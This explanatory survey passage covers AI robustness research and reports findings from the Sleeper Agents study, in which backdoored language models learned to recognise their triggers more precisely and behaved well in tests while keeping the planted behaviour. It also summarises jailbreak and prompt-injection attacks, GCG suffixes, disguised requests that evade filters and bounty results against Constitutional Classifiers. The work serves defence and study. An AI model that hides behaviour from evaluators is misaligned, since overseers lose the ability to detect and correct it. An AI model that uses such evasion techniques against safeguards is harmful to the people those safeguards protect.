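*Randomised smoothing* can work with any network design because it doesn't analyse the network's internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from a classifier that performs well under random noise. The system makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, not to the network alone.

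It works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the copies could equally well have come from the altered image, so the vote can shift only gradually. If a noisy copy receives the leading label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, that label keeps its majority for every change of total size below

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With noise of 0.5 and a *p* of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives a fuller version that also uses the probability of the second most common label. The two versions agree when that label takes all the remaining votes.

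Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a deep network, so the system estimates a lower limit from a sample of votes. This caps the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all *n* copies receive the same label, then with 99.9% confidence *p* is at least 0.001 to the power 1/*n*. With noise of 0.5, the largest radius the system can certify is therefore:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on *p* | Largest certified radius |
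|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one above it and adds less to the radius. Stronger noise would also extend the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers *p*. Sampling also makes the certificate probabilistic. At this confidence level, the estimate for a given image has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high.

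Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of total size below 0.5. A change at that limit could alter a single colour value by half the brightness range, or alter each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The 49% figure dates from 2019 and shouldn't be read as today's limit, because researchers have kept refining the method. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, lets the noise level vary between images.

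### What a bound means for text

Text has no obvious counterpart to a slight change in brightness. One workaround is to convert sentences into lists of numbers and certify a box in the space of those lists. A test set in the competition has 1,080 such boxes. Each box contains the rewordings that the designers generated for one sentence, and a small classifier should give every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. These results are hard to interpret because a counterexample may not match any real sentence, and an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box.

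Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, count added tokens instead. They consider an attacker who takes a harmful request and adds text to get it past a filter. Their procedure, *erase-and-check*, has three steps when the added text comes at the end:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to a set limit.
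3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the versions is exactly the original request. A filter that catches the original therefore catches the attacked prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ possible endings of 20 tokens, and the proof covers them all with 21 runs of the filter.

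The cost rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 30 tokens and a limit of six, the procedure has to check:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered through the prompt | 768,212 |

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by retraining DistilBERT, a small language model, and another by giving instructions to the larger Llama 2. The DistilBERT filter caught all 120 harmful test prompts in their original form, and the Llama 2 filter caught 92% of 520. Erase-and-check provably catches at least these shares after any attack within the limit. Without erase-and-check, the DistilBERT filter missed every harmful prompt once an attack had added 12 well-chosen tokens.

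Checking more versions of a prompt gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless one. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, erase-and-check still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Running time was a bigger problem. Against adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt when erasing up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

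Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but this method has no certificate, because it may skip the one version that would reveal the attack.

Even the full procedure is only as reliable as its filter. Catching 120 out of 120 prompts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the filter misses fewer than about 2.5% of similar prompts. But an attacker can use a dissimilar prompt, rewording the request until the filter misses it even with no added tokens.

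### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate gives no information about inputs outside its bound, and widening the bound eventually makes the guarantee false. Goodfellow found a handwritten 4 and 9 whose total difference was only 2.83, while random noise of size 4.8 left a 4 recognisable. No classifier can label both that 4 and 9 correctly if its certified radii around them add up to more than 2.83.

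A certificate also does not show that the network's answer is correct. If a network reads a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign, a certificate can prove that it will keep doing so under every small change to the image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it requires test images with known labels. In use, the system can compute a radius for each new image but has no label to check its answer against.

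The proof itself may also be wrong. Many verifiers analyze networks as if computers did exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and near a decision boundary the rounding can change the label. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, gave no such answers. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them.

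A checked proof would still cover only the network. If the surrounding software crops the photograph differently from how the tests did, or matches the network's outputs to the wrong list of labels, the system can fail even though the proof is valid.

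## Adversarial training of language models and their filters

Researchers have no agreed attack set for prompts comparable to the 8/255 limit for images. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, while an attacker can reword an entire request without changing its meaning. A limit on added tokens, like the one erase-and-check relies on, is precise but doesn't cover rewording.

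Searching for attacks is also harder for language models. An image attack can follow the gradient in small steps, but there are no intermediate values between tokens, so the search program has to propose replacement tokens and test them. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, say that the computation this search requires restricts the use of adversarial training for language models.

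Unlike the label of a photograph, the harmfulness of an answer is a matter of judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. The result can depend heavily on the threshold they set. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to jailbreak a protected version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Nine entries got answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model gives, but no entry got more than five when answers had to match that model's detail.

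### Training on jailbreak prompts

The most direct method is to collect or generate working jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Fu and Wang trace the first formal version to a 2024 paper by Mazeika and colleagues. Like adversarial training for images, this version has a min-max structure, with a search for the strongest jailbreak inside the training loop. Training then makes a safe reply to that jailbreak more likely and a harmful reply less likely. A second term in the loss rewards normal answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

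*Continuous adversarial training* avoids the token search. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. The training program uses projected gradient descent to find a small change to each token's embedding, of length at most ε, so that together the changes make the harmful reply most likely. It then trains the model to give the safe reply despite these changes. Users generally couldn't type these attacks, because the altered embeddings don't correspond to any token.

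It isn't obvious why this should help against attacks that users can type. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a much simpler system, a transformer without the usual non-linear steps. Its prompt contains *N* worked examples of a numerical rule, and it has to predict the next answer. An attacker may alter the last *M* examples by up to *ρ* each. After training with embedding changes of up to ε, the model's expected error under attack is at most of the order of

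(1 + *M* × *ρ*² / *N*²) × (sum of all *σ*⁴) / (smallest *σ*⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The *σ* values, called singular values, describe how strongly the embedding step stretches its input in different directions. If these are fixed, a larger ε makes the first term smaller, so training against changes in the embeddings limits the harm from changes in the input itself. But the constant remains no matter how large ε gets, and the result applies to a linear model that predicts numbers. It suggests why the method works on language models but does not prove that any of them is robust.

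The formula also suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven singular values. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. The table gives results for GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens to append to the request. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

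| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous training | With penalty | Win rate: original | Continuous training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
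| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training made every model harder to attack but worse at ordinary work, and Mistral drastically worse. The penalty restored much of Vicuna's quality but lowered Llama-3.1's further. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss a lower weight in their method (0.1) than in the standard one (0.5). The lower weight could by itself preserve more of a model's usefulness. Changing the weight of the penalty had little effect, which surprised them.

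### Concentrating on the hardest examples

The usual loss is an average over training examples, so a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable may hardly affect it. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose a method called WARDEN that gives such examples more weight. In effect, each example's weight is proportional to

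exp(loss / *t*)

where a smaller *t* concentrates training on the worst cases. Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3. With *t* = 10, they receive 31%, 31% and 38% of the weight. With *t* = 1, the third receives 79%. WARDEN either learns *t* along with the model's parameters or recalculates it at every step, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal ones.

WARDEN leaves the search for attacks unchanged, so the researchers could add it to three existing methods: continuous adversarial training; CAPO, a variant that trains on preferences between replies and needs no set of ordinary requests; and MixAT, which also trains on attacks made of real tokens. The next table averages attack success over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Its last two columns show how well each model did on 40 simple, harmless queries.

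| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets *t* | Attack success: before | After | Harmless queries: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, continuous | Learned | 10.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous | Learned | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
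| Llama-3-8B, continuous | Recalculated | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | Learned | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The gains are largest where the base method performed poorly. Some came with much worse performance on harmless queries, and a filter or model that fails on half of those is of little use to a shop. The attack success rates of zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 random trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Zhang and colleagues say that concentrating on hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training, and that they used a small test set because the attacks are expensive to run.

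A model's apparent loss of usefulness depends on the test. In this study, continuous training lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 54.4% to 53.6%. In Fu and Wang's study, the win rate of Mistral's written answers fell from 91% to 16%. The teams used different versions of Mistral and different training settings, but a model may still choose correct exam answers after it has become much worse at writing replies.

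Even without a token search, finding attacks takes up much of the computation. Developers can also alter activations deeper inside the network, which is called *latent adversarial training*. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of this method's computation. They studied language models used as classifiers, a group that includes content filters. They searched for attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trained a small add-on to the full model against them. This cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average but moderately reduced robustness. The add-on had to cover a run of tokens at the end of the input, because disturbances from earlier tokens still reached the output when it covered only the last one.

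### Separating instructions from data

Refusal is the wrong response to most prompt injections. If an email to the retailer's assistant contains a real question about an order and a hidden instruction to issue a refund, the assistant should answer the question and ignore the instruction.

StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore instructions injected into outside data. StruQ puts the user's instruction and the data in separate, marked parts of the prompt, and fine-tunes the model on examples in this format so that it learns to follow only the user's instruction. SecAlign adds preference optimisation, which raises the likelihood of the answer to the user's instruction relative to the answer to the injected one. The trained model has a strong tendency to ignore commands in the data, but the network still has no enforced boundary between instructions and data.

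Both methods were designed for models that answer immediately. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) point out in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* that a reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. A method that trains on the model's output then has to train on all of those tokens.

### Training on internal activations

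An alternative is to train the activations that produce the output. Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method described by Shah and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on selected harmful material. It pushes the activations for this material at right angles to their original directions, so that they no longer represent what the model needs to produce a harmful answer.

Activation consistency training instead makes the activations for an attacked prompt match those for a clean one. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is the same task without the injected text. For jailbreaks, it is the harmful request in plain words, which a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse. The training goes as follows:

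1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and store its activations at the last few tokens before the reply starts.
2. Run the model being trained on the attacked prompt.
3. Adjust its parameters to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of activations, at every layer.
4. Do the same with harmless prompts, each paired with itself, so that the model's ordinary behaviour changes as little as possible.

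The comparison usually covers about six tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. They are therefore the same in both prompts, and longer reasoning by the model doesn't add to the computation. Nobody has to write example answers, though someone does have to assemble the pairs of prompts.

Shah and colleagues compared this with training the model to reproduce its whole answer to the clean prompt. They used five open reasoning models and 500 injection examples, and tested each resulting model with fixed attacks and with an adaptive attacker, a small language model trained against that defended model. The adaptive attacker had eight attempts per task and succeeded if any of them worked. Against undefended models, it succeeded on nearly every task.

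On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which defence worked better depended on the attack. In one set of fixed attacks, 29.6% succeeded after activation training and 4.4% after output training. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 37.0% of tasks after activation training and 57.4% after output training. Someone who had looked only at the fixed attacks would have chosen output training, which was weaker against the adaptive attacker. Activation training also did better against the adaptive attacker on three of the other four models, though on Gemma-4-E4B neither method gave much protection. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training was more robust but made the model much worse at its ordinary tasks.

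About 100 training pairs per model were enough to cut the success rate of fixed jailbreak attacks to 4% or less on four of the five models. The adaptive attacker's success rate fell to near zero on three. MMLU scores dropped by a few points. The researchers also replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that argued for complying with the request. Models with output training often complied, while those with activation training continued to refuse. This suggests that, with activation training, the refusal is determined before the reasoning starts.

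The change inside the model is simple, so anyone who has the parameters can easily undo it. In Qwen3-8B, it is largely a shift of the activations in a single direction. Adding a strong enough shift to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made that model comply with most of them. Shah and colleagues say that attackers with access to gradients may get past the defence, and that they don't know whether it survives further fine-tuning. Their injection tests covered single exchanges in which the attacker mostly wanted a test word printed. They did not cover assistants that read documents and use tools over many steps.

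### Filters built from written rules

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train a filter, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. The filter has a narrower task than the main model, and the developer can retrain it when a new attack appears. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are such filters, aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

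The process starts with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, buying or purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The filters also train on harmless material from other sources to learn what ordinary use looks like.

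One filter reads the user's input. A second reads the answer as the main model produces it, and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can't take back what the user has already seen, so the second filter has to judge the answer before it is complete.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 entries got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public service, too much for anyone to deploy it.

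The researchers attributed the participants' better entries more to the grading than to gaps in the filters. Some participants rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that scored points through sheer length. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's results to estimate how likely someone who needs help with many steps in a row would be to get past the filters on all of them. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, because the same jailbreak would work on every step.

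An updated version used smaller filters and a longer list of permitted content. Of a large set of generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude without filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry, where legitimate users are most likely to come near the forbidden subjects.

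Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, in about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

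### The 2026 filters

Further tests found attacks in which the input and output each looked harmless, and the harm was clear only when they were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that disguising requests in this way also makes the model less capable. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The difference between the two lowered scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

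They replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they then used a lightweight filter to check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better filter. Many false alarms from the first filter are acceptable, since each leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

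The first check in the final system is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of activations that the main model already produces while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a typical open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second check, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate filter. This worked better than using either alone because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

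| System | Running cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk attacks found / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

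The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal figure comes from a month in which the filters ran on real traffic without blocking anything; they would have blocked one query in 2,000.

The evidence for better robustness is weaker because it rests on very few successful attacks. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If attempts are independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests, so attempts in different rows may not be comparable.

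Cunningham and colleagues say that testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. They define a universal jailbreak as a single attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the rubric score of an unprotected model. By the same standard, testers had found four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation and one for the exchange classifier. For the final system, they did find one high-risk attack, meaning one that succeeds on six or seven questions, after 30 hours of work.

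The bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did. According to a footnote in the paper, this took substantial effort and automated tools. A result of "none found" therefore depends on who is looking, how long they look, and how success is defined.

### Hidden triggers

All these methods depend on developers finding, or at least approximating, the inputs that make a model misbehave. Someone who tampers with the training can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the retailer's assistant might issue a refund whenever an email contains a certain odd phrase, but handle all other emails properly. A search for attacks is unlikely to find the phrase by chance.

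In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, Hubinger and colleagues planted such behaviours in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviours could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and they then behaved well in tests but kept the planted behaviour.

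This can happen because the training loss is computed only on the inputs that the search finds. If those inputs resemble the trigger without containing it, a model can reduce its loss either by dropping the behaviour altogether or by limiting it to the exact trigger. Both give the same loss, but the second makes the backdoor harder to detect.

Later work suggests that backdoors don't always survive. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines backdoors planted in tool-using models by ordinary fine-tuning, with no special effort to make them last. Further fine-tuning erased some, weakened others, left others intact, and in some cases rerouted them. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly test which of these has happened.

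*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) addresses backdoors with unknown triggers. The researchers planted eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words, with effects such as answering in German or in capital letters. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakened unknown ones, a developer could weaken an attacker's backdoors by planting and removing others. But the test was narrow because every trigger was three random words, and a real attacker could use a very different kind of trigger, such as a topic or a date.

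## Operating domains for vehicles and other physical systems

Restricting the operating domain keeps a system out of situations its developer hasn't prepared it for, whereas the training methods described so far are meant to make a model behave correctly on more inputs. Vehicle makers have the most developed version of domain restriction.

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) explains that these conditions can include limits on environment, area and time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

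The international standard ISO 34503 provides a hierarchy of terms for writing these specifications. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it covers static attributes, such as road layout, and dynamic ones, such as weather, and applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of automation. At level 3, a person must take over when the system signals, while at level 4 the system must reach a safe state by itself. A level 5 vehicle would have no domain limits.

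A specification for a small shuttle bus might look like this:

| Condition | Specification | How the shuttle can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | A mapped 6 km loop of two-lane streets, without roadworks | Satellite position and map for the loop, cameras for roadworks |
| Speed | Up to 25 mph | Wheel sensors |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, above 3 °C, visibility of at least 150 m | Rain sensor, thermometer, laser scanner |
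| Time | One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | Clock |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no police directing traffic by hand | Cameras |

Ordinary code can check the time or temperature against a limit, but recognising roadworks or a police officer's gestures takes a learned model, which can fail just as the driving model can.

Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* describes restricted operating domains for driverless metro trains, robots in safety cages, and aircraft systems that work only during take-off and landing. Highly automated systems are already practical in narrow domains, but they usually still need human supervision in very open environments.

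### From specification to a safe stop

Once developers have written the specification, the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* asks them to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, they may have to narrow them.

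The driving model also needs training and test data that cover the domain. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), proposes five steps:

1. Describe the domain in plain language.
2. Split the description into dimensions, such as road type and weather.
3. List the scenarios, or combinations of conditions, that the vehicle may meet.
4. Check which of these dimensions and conditions the existing data cover.
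5. Remove surplus data and collect what is missing.

The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Five dimensions with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and a sixth would give 4,096. Logical rules can exclude combinations that make no sense, but some of the rest will be rare and hard to record. Rabe's method also requires a minimum number of examples for each scenario, so that one foggy photograph doesn't count as covering fog. He has not yet tested the process on established driving datasets.

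On the road, a *domain monitor* compares current conditions with the specification. Suppose fog thickens while the shuttle is on its loop. If the shuttle responds only when visibility falls below 150 metres, it will already be outside its domain. It may then need another 300 metres to reach a safe stopping place, which takes about 27 seconds at 25 mph. The monitor should therefore act earlier, perhaps when visibility falls to 200 metres, to leave time for the *fallback*, the manoeuvre that takes the vehicle to a safe state. Here, the shuttle slows down and pulls into the next bay.

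### What missed exits add to the risk

A claim about safety inside the domain covers only part of the total risk. To see how much it can leave out, take some invented but not absurd numbers. Inside its domain, a vehicle fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. It strays outside in one hour out of 1,000, the monitor misses 5% of these excursions, and one missed excursion in 100 ends in a dangerous failure. The missed excursions then cause failures at a rate of

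1/1,000 × 5/100 × 1/100 = 5 in 10 million hours

which is five times the rate inside the domain. Over 10 million hours, the vehicle would stray 10,000 times. The monitor would miss 500 of these excursions, and five would end in failure, compared with one failure inside the domain.

| Change to the system | Failures inside | Failures after missed exits | Total per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
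| None | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Driving model with half the failure rate | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Monitor that misses 2.5% instead of 5% | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Narrower domain: half the failure rate inside, twice as many exits | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Even a perfect driving model would prevent only one of the six failures, while improving the monitor prevents far more. The last row shows how narrowing the domain can backfire. If the operator bans light rain, the vehicle avoids some difficult driving but has to respond whenever a shower starts during a trip.

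The table's figures are correct only if the fallback always works. The monitor in the first row detects 9,500 excursions, so if one fallback in 1,900 ended in failure, that would add five failures.

These rates also assume that nobody deliberately pushes the vehicle out of its domain. Someone who could do so at will would have a one in 2,000 chance of causing a failure on each attempt, and a much better chance if they knew which conditions the monitor misses. Even the failure rate inside the domain is hard to establish, because testers would need about 30 million failure-free hours to support it with 95% confidence.

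### Conditions that monitors miss

A monitor that checks for a list of conditions can't detect one that isn't on the list. A specification of roads, weather and daylight might well omit a city-wide loss of traffic lights. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can create another hazard when many vehicles stop at once.

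Conditions may also change too slowly for any single reading to look unusual. The National Academies cite dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes changing in satellite images. An update to a sensor's software can also make its data differ from the data the model was trained on.

Developers therefore add learned detectors, which are meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs without a list. A typical detector gives each input a score, such as the driving model's confidence in its answer, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more excursions but causes more false alarms. With excursions as rare as in the calculation above, a detector that raises a false alarm in one of every 100 ordinary hours would cause about ten needless stops for every real excursion. Passengers and operators would soon want a lower threshold, which would miss more real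 excursions.

### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

Better methods and more data may improve these detectors, but only within mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm that trains only on inside data can learn to recognise outside data. They call the task *learnable* if, as training data grow, the algorithm's average error approaches the best that its family of detectors can achieve. This must hold for every combination of inside and outside data under consideration.

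The task is not learnable in general, because data from inside and outside the domain may overlap. For example, suppose a camera produces only two images, A and B, which are equally common inside the domain. Outside it, the camera produces either only A or only B, but the developer doesn't know which. In use, half of all images come from outside the domain.

| Detector's rule | Errors if outside images are all A | Errors if outside images are all B |
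|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm at A only | 25% | 75% |
| Raise an alarm at B only | 75% | 25% |
| Always raise an alarm | 50% | 50% |
| Never raise an alarm | 50% | 50% |

The training data come from inside the domain, so they are the same in both cases. Whatever rule the algorithm produces, its error in at least one case is at least 25 percentage points above the best possible, and no amount of training data changes this. On a real road, water and clear ice can look alike in camera images. If the domain excludes freezing temperatures, adding a thermometer improves monitoring more than training on more photographs does.

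Detection can be unlearnable even when data from inside and outside the domain never overlap. An image unlike any in training might show a rare condition inside the domain or one outside it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the extended version of the work, shows that for standard fully connected networks and non-overlapping data, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

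Digital images meet that condition, but this is little help in practice. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Fang and colleagues also prove that, when all inside data belong to one class, the family of detectors must include almost every possible way of dividing inputs into inside and outside. The theorem does not guarantee that a detector could learn the right division from a realistic amount of data.

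Detection can be learned for some narrower problems. If only a limited number of inside distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on both the inside data and every kind of outside data that may appear. Fang and colleagues say that this condition can hold when outside images differ clearly from inside ones in subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

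*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which several of the negative results become positive. Some remain negative even when inside and outside data do not overlap.

A good detector for fog or roadworks is still possible. The theorems concern algorithms that never see data from outside the domain, whereas a manufacturer can collect photographs of fog. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that covers whatever unfamiliar conditions may arise.

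### A failure inside the domain

A vehicle can also fail in conditions its makers planned for, and the monitor then has nothing to detect. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In the 2025–26 school year, the Austin, Texas, school district documented Waymo cars passing stopped buses, in one case while a student was crossing the street.

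Waymo said it had installed a software fix by 17 November 2025, and in December it issued a voluntary recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. The violations continued, and by late January 2026 Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal investigators' findings on one incident in Austin. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather on a dry road, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

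The weather, road and time were ordinary, and so was encountering a school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of such encounters every week. The car had stopped correctly, but consulting a person to resolve its uncertainty introduced the error. Consulting a person therefore adds its own failure rate, which a safety calculation has to include.

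These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate per encounter, because the violations come from two school districts while Waymo's figure of "thousands" covers the whole country. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

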